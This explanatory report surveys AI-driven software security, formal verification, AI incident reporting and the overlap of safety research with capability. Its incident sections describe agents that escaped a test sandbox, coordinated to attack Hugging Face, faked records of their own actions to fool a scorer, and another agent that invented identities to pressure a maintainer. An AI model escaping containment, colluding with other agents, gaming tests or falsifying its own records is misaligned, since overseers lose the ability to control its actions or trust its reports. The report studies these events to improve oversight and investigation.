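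AI has since made flaws much easier to find, and the main delay is now in fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about 12 percent. Some of the unpatched flaws were reported recently, and others are minor. Anthropic says the work is limited by the number of people available to check findings, report them and repair the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell in November because many reports described the same flaws.

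Smaller batches seem easier to handle. FuzzingBrain, which began as one of the seven teams, reported 62 new flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had already fixed 36. That is about two reports per project, compared with more than seven for Anthropic. The curl project, which maintains a popular data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of flaws after unconfirmed AI-written ones overwhelmed its reviewers.

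Fixing the flaws in the 4,458 outstanding reports would cost only about $9 million if each took an engineer two days at $1,000 a day. But the right engineer is usually somebody who already knows that particular library, and a funder can't hire hundreds of such people in a month. Grants that let existing maintainers work on security full-time would probably help more than another search for flaws.

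AI can also write patches. Google has connected CodeMender, an agent that drafts patches, to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, partly because most large projects can't afford continuous scanning with frontier models. But Diecks warns in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that some AI-written patches pass every automated check and are still wrong, so a person has to read them. OSS-CRS reduces this problem by collecting patches from several systems and choosing the one most likely to be correct.

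Fuzzing also misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website that lets one customer open another's files. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such flaws, and the simplest ones worked best. This equally helps defenders and attackers who have small budgets.

### Proving code correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input, whereas a fuzzer can try a billion inputs and still miss the one that triggers a bug. Formal verification has been rare because it is slow. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of only about 8,700 lines of code that took roughly 20 person-years to verify.

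In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published a project that makes this look much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries. The team turned each existing fuzz test into a precise claim that, for every input below 64 megabytes, the compiled program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks. Claude wrote a proof of each claim, and a program called Rocq checked it. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects any step that doesn't follow.

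The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

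| | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library | Other parts of the same libraries |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors, failed checks | Most wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Inputs | Anything below 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Program | One thread of work, with all code in a single file | Several threads at once, code loaded while running |
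| Machine | A mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V chip | Faulty hardware, other kinds of chip |

Most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux, so the choice of chip may soon stop being a serious limit. In one case, the team went beyond ruling out crashes and proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published standard.

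A harder problem is making sure that the proof covers the right claim. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how researchers asked an AI to formalise the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct answer is 45.) The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the example is easy to check. Anthropic's project avoids some of this danger because it took its claims from existing tests and worked on the compiled code itself rather than on an AI's rewrite, which might have left something out.

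The systems a verified program runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a memory error in the unverified software that ran it.

Funders should choose small, heavily used pieces of code and make sure people will switch to the verified version, because it protects only the systems that run it. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests projects of under 200,000 lines with concrete plans for adoption.

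### Hospitals and utilities that cannot pay

Most attack victims need good security practice more than they need proofs. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) says such practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency's staff had seen since AI-assisted attacks began to rise in September 2026. None of the weaknesses were new. The attackers' tools searched more thoroughly than people do, cost little and could run continuously, so they could find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

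NCSC can count only the attacks it knows about, and its sample is most likely to miss stealthy attacks on well-run networks. Its statement came a week before AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardened Zero Energy network. If open-weight models catch up in 2027, good practice may stop a smaller share of attacks. It will still stop the easiest ones, and an attacker who has to spend hours breaking into each network will reach fewer victims than one who can log in with a forgotten password.

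Older attacks show how expensive a missing precaution can be. In 2017 the WannaCry virus disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts and cost the service an estimated £92 million. Microsoft had released the fix two months before the attack. In 2024 criminals entered Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, through a portal that required only a password. The attack cost the company's owner about $3 billion.

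Large firms can buy their own protection, and Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation intends to concentrate on organisations that can't. Governments already offer some help. The NCSC provides free services, its American counterpart scans utilities' systems for known weaknesses without charge, and a federal programme set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity. A modest addition would be a security team shared by many small hospitals. If it cost $50,000 a year per hospital, covering 2,000 rural American hospitals would cost $100 million a year. America also has about 50,000 community water systems, many with only a few staff and nobody who could install a security fix within hours.

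### Why cheap defences go unused

*Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on vital British systems within two years, and attributes weak defences to organisations buying "tech on the cheap". Price can't be the only reason, because some of the available help is free. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, reports that operators of vital systems need to use the help available as well as invest much more.

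As with DNA screening, the organisation that pays often gets little of the benefit. A landlord who cleans an office's air pays for the equipment, but the health benefits go to the tenants and the people they would otherwise have infected.

A successful defence is also hard to notice, because the harm it prevents never happens. California spent about $200 million on an emergency medical stockpile in 2006, including 50 million respirators. In 2011, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying for upkeep, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. By 2020 it badly needed respirators. The federal government similarly cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines in August 2025, five years after that technology produced the first Covid-19 vaccines.

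Using a defence can be disruptive too. Installing a software fix may mean switching off a scanner that patients are waiting for, and the fix may break something else. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, has told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. A hospital with two computer technicians can't safely install hundreds of urgent fixes, even if each one is cheap.

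Regulators could require better defences, but such rules meet resistance. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the requirement within months after several states and water industry groups sued. A funder can overcome some of these obstacles by paying for upkeep and staff as well as equipment, and by committing the money for ten years at a time. Such funding is less exciting than opening a new laboratory, and governments find it hard to provide.

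### Adaptive attackers and shared tools

All these defences work best against an attacker with limited skill, patience or time. An AI system that had escaped human control could keep trying routes until it found one that nobody had blocked, much as a buyer can keep trying DNA sellers. It could also get around the technical defences by deceiving people, as an agent did in AISI's July tests when it invented identities to pressure a software maintainer. A system that understood the defences well might design a virus that sequencing would detect late and existing vaccines wouldn't stop.

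Pandemic and cyber defences would still give some protection against a misaligned AI. An air filter removes particles however cleverly they were designed, and a correct security proof holds against any attacker within the limits of what it covers. Better-secured computers would also give an escaped AI fewer places to copy itself. But defenders increasingly rely on AI to write their patches, and an AI with hidden aims could leave weaknesses in them. Proof checkers such as Rocq guard against this only for the properties that people have specified. These defences therefore can't replace work on alignment.

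Tools for finding flaws help attackers directly. NCSC found that criminals were using software designed to test an organisation's own defences. A published patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch then becomes an easier target.

Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw private while maintainers work on it, and publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint that can later prove what it knew. Others can still find the same flaw. VulnCheck, a security company, counted more than 21,000 unreported candidates in Anthropic's backlog at one point, and asked how many attackers would exploit first. Many of the candidates may be false alarms. Still, a grant that pays only for finding flaws can leave defenders worse off if it also spreads the means of finding them, so the same grant should pay people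 to fix the flaws.

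## Recording and investigating AI incidents

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Each incident could help developers prevent a worse one, but only if someone reports it, an investigator finds the cause, other developers hear about it, and those developers change what they do. A state or charity can pay for the first three steps without slowing any AI of its own, and aviation has had a system of this kind for 50 years.

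### How aviation learns from mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

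The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, then created a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA has run the system since 1976. It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of something that seemed unsafe.
2. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it, call the reporter if anything is unclear, and remove the names.
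3. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.
4. NASA adds reports to a public database and describes common problems in a newsletter.

People also have a selfish reason to report: the FAA generally won't fine or suspend somebody who reports an accidental violation within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the system costs a few million dollars, so at $5 million each report would cost $50.

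A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates aviation accidents. It can demand evidence but can't punish anyone or make rules. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, most of which regulators and companies adopt. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but better engines, radar and cockpit warnings also contributed, and nobody knows how much of the improvement came from reporting.

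### Existing databases and reporting laws

The AI Incident Database follows the example of aviation's databases. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm from an AI system, and editors sort the reports into numbered incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents and hazards in news articles.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most leading Western developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of vital infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Act separately requires incident reports for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the EU has postponed most of its rules for those uses.

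California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police (reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack). According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can also file confidential reports, and large developers must regularly submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

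| System | Who reports | How fast | To whom | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | No deadline | The database's editors | 1,618 incident numbers by the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, software searches the news | – | – | About 17,600 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | No public total |
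| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or an emergency authority | No public total |

California must publish anonymised summaries of incident reports each year from January 2027, but the reports are exempt from its public records law. Outsiders will therefore learn roughly how many incidents there were without being able to check what happened in any of them.

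Public counts of AI incidents are a poor guide to the trend. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 (Atherton 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 between May and July. But editors often add an incident long after it happened, and for the later batch they had been working through older material, including a cluster of reports from Kosovo (Atherton 2026). Many entries, such as accidents involving self-driving cars, also have little to do with catastrophe.

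### The attack on Hugging Face

In the week of 13 July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and reached some internal data. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents involved were its own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

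The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

#### What the investigators could see

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood investigate. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They describe their evidence as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, then invited them back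 twice and supplied the rest.

The investigators couldn't question the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company had responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they say the report discloses every removal important to their conclusions.

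The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 3 million, one person would need about 100 working years to read all 1,300. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

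#### What the agents wanted

According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI's first explanation was that the agents thought Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

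Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. A few refused, but others joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help other agents. In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, agents faked records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, agents who discussed altering their records wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

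This distinction affects the remedy. Removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for reporting that they can't complete a task should help with agents that go to extremes to pass a test, but would do much less about agents that were trying to escape human control. The finding is only partly reassuring, because the investigators read the agents' stated reasons and couldn't test how they would have behaved in other circumstances.

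#### What changed

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use software tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight. It is also isolating its tests more strictly and training models to stop when a task is broken. It temporarily stopped some training too, which was a form of restraint and delayed its work.

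The investigators' remit didn't cover one important failure. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that during one training run, OpenAI sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment in unintended ways. The public has only the company's account of these mistakes.

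Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta later also disclosed incidents in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

### What a standing investigation body would cost

The NTSB has about 400 staff and spends roughly $140 million a year, or $350,000 per employee. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has around 45 staff and spends about $14 million, or a little over $300,000 per employee. Both per-employee figures are close to IFP's figure for an American AI testing centre.

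An AI investigation body would probably need to be closer in size to the Chemical Safety Board. The estimate below assumes 12 major investigations a year, each taking a team of six four months, plus a confidential reporting service.

| Item | Assumption | Cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 24 people in four teams | 8.4 |
| Confidential reporting | 12 analysts | 4.2 |
| Recommendations and follow-up | 4 people | 1.4 |
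| Support staff | 5 people | 1.8 |
| Overheads and outside experts | 20 percent of staff costs | 3.2 |
| Computing | $1 million per investigation | 12.0 |
| Total | | 31.0 |

Computing is the least certain cost. The Hugging Face investigators each used about $22,000 of computing per day at OpenAI. IFP's testing-centre budget set aside only 8 percent for computing, and the same share of this budget would pay for three or four investigations the size of the Hugging Face one. A law could make developers supply the computing free, but an investigator should be able to use a competitor's model to read the transcripts.

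The total is about three times what the American testing institute received in fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in Congress would give the institute $20 million a year, and that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs about $100 million. Putting investigators inside a testing institute would save some overheads, but the institute might have to investigate its own mistakes, as Britain's AISI did after its agents acted against outsiders in July. The NTSB is independent of the FAA so that the FAA doesn't have to investigate its own mistakes.

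An AI body would also have to work faster than the NTSB, which often takes a year or more to investigate a major accident. By then the developer might have replaced the model twice. Wijk and colleagues published six weeks after the attack ended, but only by investigating a small part of it.

### Incidents that nobody reports

Press-based databases can't include an event that no journalist hears about. The attack on Hugging Face became public because Hugging Face, a victim outside OpenAI, announced it. Without that announcement, outsiders might never have learned that the same agents later took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Mission Local describes another case, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. It became public only after Reuters reported it in September.

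KQED points out that silence from other developers doesn't mean they have had no incidents. A company that looks carefully and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that does neither, so publishing incident counts can penalise companies for good behaviour. Funders can reduce the problem by paying for legal advice for employees who want to report incidents and by funding researchers to look for unreported ones.

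A reporting law helps only if it covers the right events. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer can qualify even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to bring out that deception. In August a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Investigators have since published evidence that agents faked records, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception, so it now seems less clear whether the attack qualifies. A law meant to catch early warnings should clearly cover such an attack.

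The EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems a better fit, though it is unclear how far it covers an internal model never sold in Europe. In November California's advisers recommended expanding incident reporting, along with powers to shut down dangerous models. The state could adopt the reporting rules even if the shutdown powers, a form of restraint, proved too contentious.

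Funding can't give investigators the NTSB's power to demand evidence. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A charity could fund a larger team but couldn't remove that pressure. A government could do a little more without new legislation by buying AI only from companies that agree to report incidents and admit investigators.

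Too much legal pressure can also discourage honesty. After the attack, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and California's announced an investigation. A company that expects to be sued has reason to put as little as possible in writing. Aviation partly avoids this by protecting individuals who report incidents and keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Protecting AI company employees in the same way would make sense, but giving the companies immunity would remove one of their main reasons to prevent accidents.

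### Learning from near misses

The most serious objection is that records of past incidents may not help predict a first catastrophe. Past incidents are a better guide in aviation, where airlines fly similar aircraft on similar routes millions of times, than in AI, where models change every few months. A model capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide all traces of its earlier attempts.

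Near misses can help developers prevent disasters, because many disasters require several failures at once. Suppose an agent starts acting outside its task in one run in 100, its sandbox fails to contain it one time in 100, and monitoring then fails to stop it one time in 100. If the failures are independent and all three together cause a catastrophe, a developer doing 100,000 runs a year would expect one catastrophe every ten years. But each year it would also see about 1,000 agents leave their tasks and ten escape from their sandboxes. Investigating those ten escapes could show how to strengthen the sandbox long before monitoring also failed.

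The calculation is too optimistic for an AI that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an AI might behave well until it could defeat every safeguard at once, so the safeguards' failures would not be independent and there might be no near misses to study. Incident records are much better evidence about clumsy or impulsive misbehaviour than about patient deception. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't patient, and less careful systems may well cause trouble first.

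Comparing incidents can also reveal causes that would look like bad luck in a single case. AISI's faulty prompts in July, like many ExploitGym tasks, gave agents a problem that seemed to have no legitimate solution. AISI's incident began four days after OpenAI's first public statement but a month before the company's full report. An urgent bulletin like those NASA sends to the FAA, if it had included suspected causes, might have prompted AISI to check its instructions and restrict its agents' internet access in time.

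## Whether safety research also speeds up AI capability

A developer that learns from an incident how to keep its agents on task gets safer agents and a better product. Much safety work has side effects like this. It can make existing models more useful, so more customers pay for them. It can speed up AI progress in general by supplying new techniques or attracting investment. It can also help a rival catch up with the funder.

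These effects often occur together, but different funders care about different ones. A charity that worries about AI as a whole cares mostly about faster progress, whichever company makes it. A government that hosts frontier developers cares more about progress by rivals, and may welcome better products from its own companies.

### How an alignment method helped to sell chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, started as alignment research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it, with about 900 human judgements, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code. In early 2022 OpenAI reported using the method on its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original,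 which had 175 billion parameters.

ChatGPT came out that November, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Soon afterwards, Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). One of the critics who replied below the post guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, had advanced AI capability as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. The critic gave human feedback most of the credit, and pointed out that Anthropic was the only other developer that had been ready to use it.

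Christiano answered that developers could have made nearly as much progress by training models to imitate good conversations, and that somebody would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning. Christiano also thought that avoiding the method would only have left an easy improvement for somebody to make later, when models were more powerful.

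Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a rough test of the claim about imitation. OpenAI trained one on answers that people had rated highly and the next with full human feedback. Christiano thought the difference was real but modest. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference came from the training method.

The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano estimated that this would bring very advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that releasing ChatGPT might have brought it forward by one to four weeks in total. The critic thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it went directly towards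 general AI. Combined with Christiano's estimate for the money, that would mean a speedup of three to ten weeks.

This was a net loss for safety if the lost weeks would have reduced risk more than human feedback did. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing four weeks would then raise the chance by 0.08 points, and losing ten would raise it by 0.19. Human feedback may well have lowered the chance by more than that, because it gave developers a practical way to make models refuse harmful requests and gave researchers a working method whose failures they could study.

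Training on human feedback is so profitable that companies would probably have developed it soon anyway to sell chatbots. If so, safety researchers only made it arrive a little earlier, so the larger estimates of the harm are probably too high, and the benefit of their work is smaller too.

### Safety tests that rise with capability

One case can't show how much safety work overlaps with capability in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for the overlap in the tests that researchers use to measure safety:

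1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the weighted average that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured about 71 percent.
3. They gave the same models a range of safety tests and arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer.
4. They measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

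The measure in the last step is Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, ρ is 0.8. ρ is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety test that correlates with capability more strongly than that hardly measures anything separate from it. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low.

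| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that people have disguised | −0.31 |
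| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text-based games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests rose closely with capability. On the tests at the bottom of the table, more capable models were less safe. Ren and colleagues call presenting a capability gain as safety progress "safetywashing", and warn that researchers have a motive to do this in grant applications.

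Whether calibration appears to track capability can depend on the formula used to measure it. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 70 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards right answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

This evidence shows that more capable models score better on many safety tests anyway, not that safety research makes models more capable. A funder who pays for a higher TruthfulQA score may therefore get an improvement that the next model would have had without the funding. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve, such as jailbreaks.

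Their criticism of research on overseeing very capable AI is less convincing. They count QuALITY as a test of such oversight and describe many of the methods built around it as repackaged capability work. But researchers can use QuALITY in a debate experiment to test whether a weak judge gives better answers after hearing the arguments. That experiment would not be capability research even if the debaters' own reading scores tracked capability perfectly.

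Readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, raised other objections. More capable models are usually newer, so they may score well because their developers gave them more safety training. Somebody could also lower a test's correlation with capability by picking models with unusual amounts of safety training. Another reader pointed out that the correlation can be high even if all the models score almost the same, so nobody could use such a test to advertise much progress. adamk accepted that the correlations depend on the models chosen and might not last, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist.

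The study also left out areas without established tests, including interpretability and the detection of hidden behaviours.

#### Later studies

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports how 53 models scored on 56 tests, 39 of them about safety. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that the original finding applied only to older models.

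Scores on refusal tests did not track capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise its refusal score by making its product worse. Results from tests marked by an AI judge were more alike than results from tests meant to measure the same quality, so part of any correlation may come from the marking.

The evidence on AI agents is less settled. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across about 20 models, capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether it had really changed. In a separate comparison of two safety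 tests, a correlation of −0.64 among seven models suggested a trade-off, but this apparent trade-off disappeared among 18 models. Funders should be suspicious of any such figure that comes from only a few models.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Together, the studies suggest that more capable models mostly know more about safety but often don't behave more safely. The unsafe-behaviour tests in Desai and colleagues' study are an exception, so a funder still has to measure each new test's correlation with capability.

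### When safety gives the payer an advantage

Governments sometimes welcome safety research that makes models more useful. When the UK government announced the Alignment Project, it argued that solving alignment would keep Britain competitive and remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, which is a lack of trust. A bank won't let an AI agent move money if it can't rely on the agent, so a company that makes agents reliable has something valuable to sell.

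This makes alignment research easier to fund. A minister who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can still support the research as industrial policy, and whoever pays for it may recover some of the money through economic growth.

The same argument makes the effect on risk less certain. If a method halves the danger of each use but trust in it triples the number of uses, the total danger rises by half. Customers also pay for reliability on everyday tasks, which may do little to prevent rare, deliberate misbehaviour by a very capable system. A programme judged by how widely its methods are adopted could drift towards everyday problems.

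Public money also adds less where safety is profitable, because developers already have a strong reason to fund work that helps sell their products. A state or charity therefore gets more for its money from research that no customer would pay for, which also tends to speed up capability the least.

### What rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four dangers of joint safety research. It could advance AI capability everywhere, or a rival's in particular. It could also expose national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They also compare four kinds of work.

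| Work | Example | Main danger in sharing it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about chips or security, and a partner may build in a way to cheat | Lower |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | States may bend standards to suit their own companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A rival may use it to build more capable AI | Higher |
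| Evaluations | Testing models together for hacking ability | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also improve it | Higher |

Verification is relatively safe because it mostly confirms claims that a country or company has already made. Protocols mostly record what every party already knows. Sharing something more concrete has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

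Sharing evaluations is dangerous largely because it can reveal the techniques that testers use to get the best out of a model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A tester who shares a new technique like this may give other developers a way to improve their models.

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, is more optimistic about evaluations. It lists some evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, as work that competitors could gain from sharing, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Both views can be right because evaluations differ. A realistic test of attacks on a power grid could show a rival how to carry one out, while a test for false or biased answers reveals no secrets.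 General testing software, such as AISI's Inspect, is also much safer to share than a computing cluster.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the dangers of cooperation but not its benefits, and their four areas leave out most alignment and interpretability research. Their distinctions are still useful for ordinary grants, because every rival can read what a grantee publishes. For example, a funder could ask for full publication of verification tools but let testers keep private their best techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities.

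### Which measures have the largest spillovers

The order below runs from the largest likely spillover to the smallest. It is a judgement, because nobody has measured these spillovers on a common scale.

| Measure | How it could raise AI capability | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | New training methods make models more useful or cheaper to train | High for training methods, low for theory |
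| Interpretability research | Developers use what they learn about a model to improve it | Moderate |
| AI tools for finding and fixing software flaws | The same techniques produce better coding agents | Moderate |
| Training researchers | Some fellows move into capability work | Low to moderate |
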